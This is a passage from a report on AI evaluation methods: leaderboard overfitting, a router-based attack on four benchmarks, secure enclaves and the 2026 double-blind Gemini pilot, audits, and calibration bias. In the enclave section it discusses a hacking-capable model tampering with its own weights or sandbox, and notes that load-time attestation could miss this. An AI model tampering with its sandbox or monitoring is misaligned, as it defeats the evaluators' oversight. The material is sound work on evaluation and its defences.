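The Ladder is designed for users who agree on what "best" means. But one user may want a model for coding, another for translation, and a third for both. Allouah and Duchi studied leaderboards where users can choose how to weight the criteria, and the evaluator reports the best score so far under those weights.

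Their two-criterion example shows what changes. Call the criteria mathematics and coding, and suppose three models arrive in turn:

- Model A gets 10% of the mathematics tasks wrong and 90% of the coding tasks.
- Model B gets 40% of each wrong.
- Model C gets 90% of the mathematics tasks wrong and 10% of the coding tasks.

With equal weights, A has an error of 50% and B has an error of 40%, so B becomes the best by 10 points. C has an error of 50%, so a Ladder with one total would never show it. But for a user who cares only about coding, C has an error of 10% and beats B by 30 points. Each model has been the best for some user, so the evaluator has had to reveal something about all three.

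*Frontier capacity* is the largest number of models that can arrive one after another, each beating all the earlier ones by a set margin under some permitted weighting. With a single total score and a margin of 10 points, the capacity is 11, because the error can fall from 100% to zero in ten steps. If users can view five areas but only one at a time, the capacity is 51. If they can weight the areas however they like, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of areas for a small enough fixed margin.

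For a fixed number of criteria, the number of tasks needed still grows only as $\log k$. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times $\log k$, the number of tasks needed grows as $\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for an evaluator who must return an accurate score for every model. Raising $k$ from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the requirement in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second. Between these two cases, the number of tasks needed to handle adaptive use rises exponentially with the number of criteria.

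The proof shows how an attacker can use the leaderboard to answer questions about the hidden tasks. The attacker prepares a long sequence of profiles (sets of scores, one per criterion), each certain to be best under its own weighting, and shifts each one slightly by an amount that depends on a question about the tasks. Since a model with that profile is sure to win, the leaderboard has to report its score, which reveals the answer. The earlier hardness results then apply again.

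Naming only the winner, without a score, doesn't keep scores secret. The attacker can submit two models together, one with an unknown score and one with a known score, and see which wins. Each result shows whether the unknown score is higher or lower than the known one, so the attacker can find it by repeating the comparison with better and better guesses.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a list of profiles, and for each new submission it works as follows:

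1. The program computes the model's score on every criterion.
2. It looks for the weighting under which the model would most improve on the list.
3. It adds noise to the comparison, as in differential privacy, and checks whether the improvement exceeds a margin.
4. If so, it adds a noisy version of the profile to the list. Otherwise the list stays as it was.
5. It reports the best score on the list under the weighting the user asked for.

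The program has to consider every weighting in step 2, even if the current user asked for only one. A model might be perfect at coding and hopeless at mathematics. If the program discarded it because the current user wants mathematics, the next user, who wants coding, would get the wrong answer.

Frontier capacity limits how often the list can grow, and so how much the evaluator reveals. This limit gives the $\log k$ rate when there are few criteria, but the constants are very large. For five freely blended criteria and an accuracy of 10 points, the paper's general limit on the list's length is about ten trillion, so the number of submissions is the only limit that matters. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler method could work with realistic amounts of data.

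### An attack on four language-model tests

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the problem arises on real tests by attacking archived results from four, each with five to ten criteria. They split the tasks into a small part for choosing two models with different strengths, a part the attacker could use repeatedly, and a held-out part about twice as large. The attacker submitted random routers between the two models and combined the promising ones by majority vote.

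Under single-score feedback, the leaderboard showed the attacker a new total only when it set a record. Under profile feedback, it showed a router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Each test had 250 trials. A trial produced a "false winner" if the final router ranked first against the real models on the reused tasks but not on the held-out ones.

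| Test | Criteria | Reused tasks | Submissions | Score gap: profiles / single score | False winners: profiles / single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.36 / 3.86 points | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.54 / 7.22 points | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.62 / 2.00 points | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.93 / 3.48 points | 100% / 61.2% |
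| Average | | | | 8.36 / 4.14 points | 95.2% / 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference, at any point in a trial, between the published best score and the best score on the held-out tasks. The gaps given are 90th percentiles across trials, so about one trial in ten had a larger gap. No final router ranked first on the held-out tasks in any trial.

The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite. With ten criteria, the leaderboard published the profiles of almost 13,000 random routers because each counted as best in some respect. With a single total, it published almost none, because a real model had already set a record they couldn't beat. Requiring a clear improvement helps, but not enough. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut false winners to 66.8% with profiles and 8.4% with single scores. Larger margins cut them further but eventually hid genuine improvements.

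Single scores were not safe either, since they still produced false winners in about half the trials. But the attack used far more submissions than any evaluator with a small secret set would accept. The researchers could make that many because they could score each router from archived results without running a model.

### Does ordinary development run into this?

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would cause such overfitting. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models, then checking whether the gains also appeared on fresh tasks. The problem may be milder in practice than in theory. If models that are better at mathematics are usually better at coding too, few of them rank first under an unusual weighting, and the frontier capacity of real models is small.

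Recent studies of ordinary development are reassuring, but they concern single scores. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five datasets. For each of 40 combinations of model and dataset, they repeatedly tried 30 random choices of settings such as the learning rate. Choosing the settings by test score instead of by score on separate data inflated the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings stayed the same on three datasets, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two.

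The stable rankings depend on models having equal access to the test data. If one model had used the test data and its rivals hadn't, it would have overtaken a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. Fregonara and colleagues also note that random search is a weak test, because it doesn't use earlier scores to choose what to try next.

Bertran and colleagues offer a reason why ordinary development overfits so little. They had one agent describe a successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words) and gave the description to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation data. The fresh agent matched or came close to the original model's score in 38 of 41 cases. A strategy that fits into 32 tokens can't contain much information about particular test examples. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, fresh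 agents could not reproduce the gains from descriptions this short.

### Comparing feedback policies

Evaluators rarely use the Ladder in its pure form, but they have other ways to limit feedback. The table compares them for a set of 120 tasks, 24 in each of five areas. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question.

| Policy | Most that one submission can reveal | What it hides from honest developers |
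|---|---|---|
| Result for every task | 120 bits | Nothing about the score |
| Score for each area | About 23 bits | Which tasks the model failed |
| One total | About 7 bits | Where the model is weak |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | How far the model is from the pass mark |
| Delayed release | The same, but later | Whether a change worked, until the release |
| Limit on submissions | The same, but less often | The effect of most changes |

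Full task results are the most useful feedback, but they also pose the greatest risk to secrecy. On a yes/no test, they reveal the whole answer key after a single submission. On open-ended tasks they reveal less, unless the provider has logged the run and can use them to see which of the logged answers are right. ARC Prize publishes such details only for its public tasks, so developers can study their failures there. This is a good compromise as long as the public tasks resemble the secret ones.

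Area scores are of limited use on small test sets. With 24 tasks in an area and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 10 points, so a developer who sees 42% for coding and 58% for mathematics learns very little. Honest users therefore lose almost nothing if an evaluator with 120 tasks in total withholds these scores. They lose more on a test with thousands of tasks, because someone choosing a model for translation needs to know how well it translates.

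A pass/fail result reveals little per submission, but its safety depends on the pass mark. On a yes/no test with a pass mark of 50%, the results give a majority-vote attacker everything the attack needs. With a pass mark of 90%, every random answer sheet fails, so the attacker learns nothing. But a developer whose model already scores close to 90% could still test small random changes to the model. The Ladder is better in this respect because its pass mark rises after every success.

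Delaying the release of scores slows developers down but doesn't make the scores less informative. An attacker can still combine 100 exact scores released on the same day. Delay works better if each round of scores comes from a different part of the secret set. Blum and Hardt cite an earlier method based on this idea, whose error grows with the number of rounds $r$ as $\sqrt{r \log(k)/n}$. Quarterly releases would mean four rounds a year, however many models each round contained.

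Submission limits are crude but effective, and the easiest measure to explain. In 2015, according to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle relied mainly on these limits and to a lesser extent on rounding scores. Chaibub Neto and colleagues object that both measures also prevent honest participants from improving their models. That objection is fair in a medical contest, where the aim is to get the best possible model from scarce data, but it carries less weight when the aim is to measure a finished product.

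ARC Prize draws the same distinction in its testing policy, under the heading "Not a Development Tool". It tests models to assess their performance, and providers should not expect repeated rounds of optimisation based on the results. It also chooses which models to test, partly to limit exposure of its secret tasks. But the policy doesn't make the scores less exact. ARC Prize publishes them within 30 days of a model's release, or of the test if the model is already public, and any developer can use them when building the next model.

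The low number of tests, recently fewer than three per developer, probably protects the set more than the rule does. Picking the best of three equally good, independent models that each solve about 90% of tasks would inflate the winner's score on 120 tasks by only about 2 points. For a set of that size, testing a few finished models and publishing one total for each is more practical than the Ladder, which would need thousands more tasks for its guarantee to be useful. But honest developers then have to use public tasks to find out whether a particular fix worked.

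## Can a model be tested without its developer seeing the tasks?

Returning fewer scores doesn't hide the prompts an evaluator sends through a developer's API. To hide them, the evaluator has to run the model somewhere the developer can't look. That is easy if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In August 2026 Google let two outside organisations do this with a model whose weights are secret, using sealed hardware in Google's own cloud. The tests went ahead, but the testers still had to trust Google in several ways.

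### Who has to trust whom

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) explains that ways of testing on secret tasks differ mainly in whom the parties have to trust. If the evaluator tests through an API, it has to trust the developer not to train on the prompts, even under a retention agreement. If the weights are public, the evaluator can run the model on its own machines, but everyone else has to trust the evaluator to run the test properly.

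An open-weight model is often the best choice for calibration. Evaluators who want to compare their setups can agree on any reference model, and a downloaded one never changes and sends no prompts to anyone. But testing an open-weight model can't reveal a fault in an evaluator's connection to a commercial API, and it doesn't help a safety institute that needs to test a particular closed model.

Developers of closed models guard their weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer and the evaluator each need something the other wants to keep secret. It argues that research on outside testing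 has mostly protected the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's. One example is OpenAI's o3, which ARC Prize tested only on its semi-private tasks because using the fully private ones would have meant sending them through OpenAI's API.

A third party could hold both the model's weights and the tasks, but the developer and the task owner would have to trust it completely, and it would be an obvious target for thieves. The alternative is a machine that both sides can use without being able to look inside.

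### How a secure enclave works

The owner of an ordinary cloud computer can, in principle, read everything in its memory. The owner can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. A *secure enclave*, a sealed part of the computer, protects against both.

When an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the processor, which destroys it when the enclave stops. An engineer who examined the memory would find only encrypted data.

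The customer still needs to know that a distant machine really is an enclave and is running the right program. *Remote attestation* is the procedure for checking this. It relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. An evaluator with 120 secret tasks would proceed as follows:

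1. The evaluator works out the *hash* of the software it expects to find. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
2. The enclave starts. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the testing program, records the hash of the next layer before handing over control.
3. The evaluator sends the enclave a random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the recorded hashes, the random number and a new public key.
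5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The random number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
6. If everything matches, the evaluator uses the public key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and sends the tasks through it.

Matching hashes are reassuring only if the evaluator knows what the software does. The source code should therefore be public and its build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and so the same hash. The manufacturer keeps the lowest layers, inside the chip, secret. Trask and colleagues accept this partly because those layers are identical for every customer, so a cloud company can't use them to single out one evaluator.

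The protection depends on the chip maker and the cloud company not conspiring. It also depends on the software, because an enclave would run even a program that sent every task to the developer. An enclave's operating system therefore has no remote login, and its programs can send out little or nothing.

### Two secrets in one machine

Enclaves were designed to protect one customer from a cloud company, but in an AI test they have to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. Both read a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each then uses attestation to confirm that an enclave is running that program, and enters the amount of their wealth.

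The millionaires' method works because they can read the whole program. But a developer's inference code, which turns weights and a prompt into an answer, contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may not want to show how it grades. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list can include functions that add or multiply blocks of numbers, but none that open a network connection. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden code against the list. The evaluator can then approve code it can't read, because that code has no way to send the tasks anywhere.

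### The August 2026 pilot

A *double-blind evaluation* is a test in which the developer cannot see the tasks and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 27, 2026) announced the first such test of a "proprietary, frontier class AI model", Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. "Frontier class" is too strong a label, since Google had introduced the model a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest in its family.

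Two organisations tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test that the benchmarking group MLCommons runs. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and were designed to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other things. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own unreleased prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both used PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined for submitting, approving and running confidential code.

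In Trask and colleagues' procedure, one side rents the enclave, and its only special power is to switch the enclave off. Each side checks the attestation report. If their programs have to work closely together, they can first exchange mock versions, such as invented prompts in the right format. Each side then uploads its real code with its weights or prompts, and reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve, and sends the results to the recipients they agreed on beforehand.

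For AVERI's run, the enclave was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its own staff graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

Neither test produced a public safety score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few small-scale figures (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free API use from several developers, including Google DeepMind. Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or the cost, but they identify the main bottleneck as the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

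The pilot therefore shows that the arrangement can work, but not whether it gives the same scores as an ordinary test. An evaluator could check by running public tasks on the same model both in the enclave and through the API. That comparison would be essential before anyone used an enclave to produce reference results.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design. Rewriting Gemini's inference code to use only functions from open libraries would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all of the code and that the agreed list could not cover all of it. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds, because they include Google's private signing keys. Google's own services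 also check the chip's attestation report and confirm that it is valid.

Google would probably have had to cheat deliberately to see the test prompts. Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong, but the setup is still a large improvement on testing through an API.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, in which nothing was secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tasks. Everyone could also see the model's architecture. With all the participants on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning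 the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

Half an hour is not much time to spend on an important test, but the participants had very little code to review and no secrets to argue about. A company's lawyers would presumably need longer to approve putting its best model on shared hardware.

The 2024 trial was better designed in one respect: its enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, which neither participant owned, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. In 2026 the secrets were real, but the developer's own company ran the cloud and checked the attestation.

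### What the protection costs in speed

The reports on both OpenMined trials cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% for the slowdown from confidential mode. Rajore and colleagues measured the slowdown for TRUCE, an open-source platform for testing models on private tasks. They ran four models on an ordinary machine with an H100, then again with the chip in confidential mode. They also tried EzPC, a purely cryptographic method in which the developer's and evaluator's machines compute the answer together by exchanging messages that look random to both.

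| Model and test | Ordinary machine | Enclave | EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, judging the sentiment of sentences | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms (+18%) | 1,322 ms |
| VGG16, sorting photographs | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms (+5%) | 329 ms |
| Airavata, logical inference in Indian languages | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms (+2%) | 12,157 ms |
| Llama 2 7B, predicting the last word of a passage | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms (+1%) | 12,269 ms |

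The times are per example, averaged over ten examples. The enclave added almost no time for the two larger models. It added 18% for BERT, but that is only a quarter of a millisecond.

EzPC is far slower, but the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip maker. On Llama 2 it took about 230 times as long as the ordinary machine, and the two computers exchanged about 39 gigabytes per example. Rajore and colleagues call this "tractable", which is fair for predicting one word, but a current model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and each word would need further rounds of messages. EzPC also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which most developers keep secret, and its fastest form assumes that both sides follow the protocol. Of the two methods, only enclaves are practical for large closed models.

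### What an enclave leaves open

Researchers have repeatedly found ways into earlier enclaves. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from indirect traces, such as how long a calculation takes. Fault injection disturbs a chip to cause errors that reveal secrets, and other attacks recover data left in a processor's internal buffers. In their report on the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues argue that such discoveries helped enclaves on ordinary processors mature, but note that the version for AI chips was still in public beta.

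Many of these attacks are easier for someone who controls the machine, so the choice of cloud matters. An evaluator would prefer one that doesn't belong to the developer's parent company. The developer, though, may be unwilling to put its weights in a competitor's data centre, where they would be exposed to the same attacks. A cloud company with no AI models of its own, or a government data centre, would suit both sides better.

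The largest models are also much too big for the pilot's setup. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 chips like the pilot's 80-gigabyte H100. The connections between the chips would need encryption, and even then the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues name large clusters as their next step.

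Long agent tasks conflict with enclaves in a more basic way. An enclave is safe because almost nothing can leave it, so an agent inside it can't search the live web. It has to work with saved pages instead, which changes the task. A model that grades the answers has to run inside the enclave too.

Trask and colleagues suggest that attestation could help with testing models that are good at hacking. If a model tampered with its own weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems optimistic, because the enclave takes its hashes as the software loads. They warn in the same report that someone with a remote login could change the code after the enclave had sent its signed hash. To detect tampering by a model during a test, the enclave would have to keep checking itself while the test ran.

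An enclave also doesn't guarantee that the developer has supplied the right model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. The agreed program can record the hash of the weights it loads, and matching hashes prove that two tests used the same file. That would be very useful for calibration, because a reference result applies to one exact model. But customers who reach the model through an API can't check the hash. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design, though someone would still have to verify that developers used them truthfully.

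An enclave doesn't stop a developer from using scores to overfit, since Google received AVERI's findings even though it never saw the prompts. But an enclave could help enforce a limit on what the developer learns. Both sides approve the program before it runs, so they could agree on one that releases only a pass or fail, or a single rounded total, and the enclave would release nothing else.

### Checking a test that nobody can read

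The better an evaluator hides its tasks, the harder it is for outsiders to judge their quality. A test presented as a measure of general intelligence might consist mostly of coding problems, or a tenth of its reference answers might be wrong. The evaluator might also favour a paying client. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also runs private tests of their models. If the training data and test data follow similar patterns, its clients could gain an advantage without seeing any test questions.

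Truong and colleagues propose the split described earlier, keeping the content private and the design public. To support keeping the content private, they cite an economic model in which a principal hides how much each measure of performance will count. An agent who doesn't know the weights has to spread its effort over all the measures, much as a developer who can't see the tasks has to improve the underlying skill.

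The SAT is their model for both secrecy and disclosure. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications, its reasons for testing each skill, and studies of how well scores predict college grades for different groups of students. Outside specialists also monitor how individual questions perform.

NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test applies a similar policy to software. The test is open to any company and, like NIST's AITE programme, uses hidden data. NIST often keeps the photographs secret even after the test ends. It publishes its protocols, reports standard error rates, such as how often a system mistakes one person for another, and examines whether errors are more common for some demographic groups. Truong and colleagues rate the openness of the test's design as only moderate, because outsiders learn little about the specific tasks.

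Both tests are easier to trust than most secret AI tests would be, because the College Board can compare its scores with students' later grades and NIST can know who is in a photograph. A secret AI task may have no such outside check, and the answer key to a very hard problem may be wrong.

The boundary between content and design is also unclear. Truong and colleagues count the rules for marking answers and combining results as private content, yet they want the public to know how scores are derived. For calibration, at least the participating evaluators must share those rules in full. The institutes that tested Llama-3.1 got different results largely because their programs extracted answers differently, and they could not have discovered this if each had kept its marking secret.

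Some critics would publish everything and keep adding new tasks, because any secrecy favours insiders. Others would publish nothing, because even a specification helps developers train for the test. A specification does help them, but it is probably still worth publishing, because a score has little value if nobody knows what it measures.

### Audits and locked boxes

A public design can't show that the hidden tasks follow it. For that, someone independent has to look at them. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor choose tasks at random and check each one. If all $\kappa$ of them are good, the chance of such a clean result when a share of at most $\alpha$ of the whole set is good is about

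$$\alpha^{\kappa}$$

or less. With 100 tasks checked and a standard of 95%, this is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A clean audit is therefore strong evidence that at least 95% of the tasks are good, provided that the auditor can recognise a bad one.

Showing an auditor 100 tasks exposes little of a set of thousands, but most of a set of 120. The formula overstates the sample needed from a small set, because the auditor never draws the same task twice, but reaching the same confidence would still take 61 of the 120 tasks. Exposing that many may be acceptable if the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement. The owner can also run an automatic audit inside an enclave that reveals only whether the set passed. Such an audit can find duplicates or missing answers, but it can't reliably judge whether a difficult proof is correct.

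An owner could cheat by waiting to see which task numbers the auditor picks and then writing good tasks for those numbers. A *cryptographic commitment* prevents this by making the owner fix the tasks before the auditor picks, without revealing them. In a simple version, the owner adds a long random string to each task and its answer and publishes a hash of the whole. Nobody can work back from the hash to the task, and the random string stops anyone from confirming a guess. When the owner later reveals the task and the string, the auditor recomputes the hash, which will not match the published one if the owner has changed even one word.

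Commitments prove that the audited tasks existed before the auditor chose them, but not that the owner used the same tasks to test a model. The owner could keep a good set for auditors and a poor one for developers. To rule this out, Rajore and colleagues propose giving auditors and developers the same commitments. The owner would then prove that the test used the committed tasks with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An enclave makes this simpler because it can open the commitments itself, check that the tasks match and only then run the model.

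The same method would work well for calibration. An institute could commit to its 120 tasks, their answers and the reference results before other evaluators begin. It then couldn't secretly replace tasks or change the reference score if its own later measurements turned out badly. When it retired a task, it could open the commitment for that task so that anyone could check the old result.

Neither an audit nor a commitment shows that the tasks have stayed secret. Epoch AI could have made valid commitments to every FrontierMath problem before testing o3, even though OpenAI had a copy of most of the problems and solutions.

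## Can evaluators overfit to the calibration tasks too?

An evaluator that knows the calibration tasks and the expected score can adjust its prompts, tools, time limits and grading until it gets that score, and still measure badly on other tasks. This need not be cheating, since a wrong score is a reason to look for faults, and an evaluator that looks for long enough will usually find something to change. But once it has used the score to choose its settings, matching the expected score is only weak evidence that those settings are right.

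### Two faults that cancel out

In the earlier invented example, an evaluator scores 38% on 120 tasks where the reference score is 50%. Its setup cuts off long answers, so 14 of the model's 60 correct solutions never reach the grader. The evaluator misses this fault but notices that the grader rejects many answers that look nearly right, so it relaxes the marking. The grader now accepts 14 wrong answers, and the score rises to exactly 50%.

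The evaluator then tests two new models with the same settings:

| Model (invented numbers) | Tasks really solved | Correct answers cut off | Wrong answers accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60 (50%) | 14 | 14 | 60 (50%) |
| Slow, careful model | 84 (70%) | 30 | 4 | 58 (48%) |
| Quick, careless model | 36 (30%) | 0 | 24 | 60 (50%) |

The careful model is 40 points better than the careless one, but the evaluator reports it as 2 points worse. The two faults cancel only for the model the evaluator used for tuning. A second reference model that behaved differently would probably have exposed them, so it is much safer to calibrate on several models than on one.

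An evaluator can also pass without changing its setup. Suppose the setup gives the reference model 43% on average instead of 50%, and the calibration organiser accepts any score within 3 points. With the run-to-run standard error of 2.7 points from the first section, a single run passes about 7% of the time. If the evaluator runs the tasks ten times and submits the result closest to 50%, it passes about half the time. The organiser can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and asking for the results of every run.

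Honest repairs can look like overfitting from outside. For example, Singapore's Llama-3.1 score moved towards the other two institutes' scores, but only after the teams had found specific causes for the difference. A repair is convincing if the evaluator can identify the fault and would have fixed it even if that had moved the score further from the expected result.

The evaluator should also confirm the repair on calibration tasks that it didn't use while looking for the fault. Holding back 60 of the 120 tasks for this raises the standard error of a single run from 2.7 to 3.9 points, but averaging ten runs lowers it to 1.2.

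### Tuning prompts for the best score

Evaluators also tune their settings to get a higher score, because a badly chosen prompt can make a capable model look weak. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when someone tries many prompts on a set of tasks and reports the best result. The winning prompt's score tends to be too high, just as the winning model's score does when a developer picks the best of twenty models. This effect is called the *winner's curse*.

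In one simulation with 500 test tasks and equally good prompts, the highest-scoring of 3 prompts scored 1.5 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 50 scored 4 points too high. When two equally able systems competed, one choosing from 50 prompts and the other from 3, the system with 50 came first in 94% of trials.

The paper's method, SIREN, separates tuning from reporting:

1. A tuning program searches for good prompts on its own tasks and hands over a fixed shortlist.
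2. SIREN takes a separate pool of tasks and splits it at random into two halves. It scores every prompt on one half and gives higher-scoring prompts more weight.
3. It scores the prompts on the other half and takes the weighted average.
4. It repeats this for ten random splits, averages the results and calculates a margin of error.

Within a split, no task helps both to choose a prompt and to report how well it did.

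Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on 11 open-weight models with mathematics and law questions from the public benchmark MMLU-Pro, using two tuning programs and four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. Measured against a common reference, the best prompt's score was off by 1.85 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. They also compared SIREN with PromptEval, an earlier method that estimates the scores of many prompts from a sample of the results. On mathematics with one of the tuning programs, PromptEval's average error ranged from 8.75 points too low to 1.95 too high, depending on the budget and sample size. SIREN's average error in the same tests never exceeded 0.09 points.

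These comparisons make SIREN look better than it is. The common reference is the score of SIREN's own weighted mix of prompts. The weights are almost equal (a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%), so the reference is close to the shortlist's average, and a good prompt should beat it. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, for example, one reference score was 21.3%, while the best prompt scored 32.4%. A prompt chosen on one part of the pool still scored 30.4% on the rest, so most of that gap was a real difference between prompts.

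Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they judge each method by how the prompts it chose would score on fresh tasks. The average error is then 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. But this probably understates the best score's error, because the "fresh" tasks were random redraws from the same pool, so a prompt that scored well on the pool by chance would tend to score well on the redraws too.

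A better guide is how far the winners' scores fell on tasks that weren't used to choose them. Averaged over all 176 combinations, scores from repeated splits of this kind were about 0.8 points below the best score, so the winner's curse was real but small. However, MMLU-Pro has 1,101 law questions, and on a set of 120 tasks, luck would inflate the best score roughly three times as much.

For calibration, SIREN's separation of tuning from reporting is more useful than its weighting, because an evaluator that tunes towards a known score can rate some models too high and others too low.

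### Declared and blind tests of laboratories

Chemical and medical laboratories have had this problem for decades. In a *proficiency test*, an organiser sends samples to several laboratories and compares their results with a known or agreed value. The test is *declared*, or open, if the laboratories know that the samples are a test, and *blind* if the samples are disguised as ordinary work.

A laboratory can easily give a sample special treatment if it knows the sample is a test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, though they measure a customer's sample only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments first. An AI evaluator does something similar if it averages ten runs on the calibration tasks but tests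 new models only once. The average is good for finding a constant error, but it hides how much single runs vary.

The best-known warning is *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, JAMA, 1985). In a study by the US Centers for Disease Control, 13 laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics received test samples disguised as patients' own. Depending on the laboratory, they missed between 19% and 100% of the samples containing amphetamines, and between 0% and 100% of those containing cocaine. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew were tests.

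Miss rates like these partly reflect poor laboratories, so they can't show how much of the problem came from the disguise. Measuring that requires sending the same laboratories similar samples, both disguised and undisguised. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) used this design in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, with fifty volunteer commercial laboratories. They added drugs to clean urine at levels typical of casual use, and left some samples clean to catch false positives. AI evaluators could similarly include a few tasks that have no correct solution. The relaxed grader in the invented example above might well have accepted an answer to one of them.

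Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, compared a declared programme with a double-blind one and found that in most cases the differences were too small to matter clinically. They still suggest occasional blind tests, to deter laboratories from taking special care with test samples.

The two fields may differ because measuring lead requires little judgement, whereas drug screening requires laboratories to judge what counts as a positive result. AI evaluation involves even more judgement, since the evaluator chooses the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the marking rules. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a declared calibration would overstate the performance of AI evaluators more than that of lead laboratories.

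### Easy tests and false confidence

A declared test can also mislead because it is too easy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examined tests in which firearms examiners decide whether bullets came from a particular gun. Error rates on the main commercial tests are usually 1% or less. In a 2023 test, however, none of the four questioned bullets came from the gun. One was easy to rule out because it came from a different type of gun. For the other three, 19% of answers were false matches, and 22% of examiners made at least one.

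The usual tests and the 2023 test were all declared, so secrecy can't explain the difference, and the content of the test is a more likely cause. The president of the company that sells these tests has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier, and an organiser that charged AI evaluators for calibration would have the same incentive. Some examiners also told a review committee that outside information or expectations had influenced their answers. An AI evaluator that knows the reference score has a similar expectation.

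Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to checks on an instrument and note that "Passing calibration does not guarantee accurate field measurements". Failing is still a good reason to distrust the instrument. The same is true of AI evaluators, especially if the calibration tasks are easier than the tasks they normally use.

Blind tests are possible in forensic work, but they take a lot of preparation. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, declared tests differ from real cases in packaging, paperwork and distribution. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore studied how evidence normally reached each of its departments before it made imitation cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme now covers fields from toxicology to fingerprints and runs alongside the declared tests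 that accreditation requires.

### Stopping laboratories from copying each other

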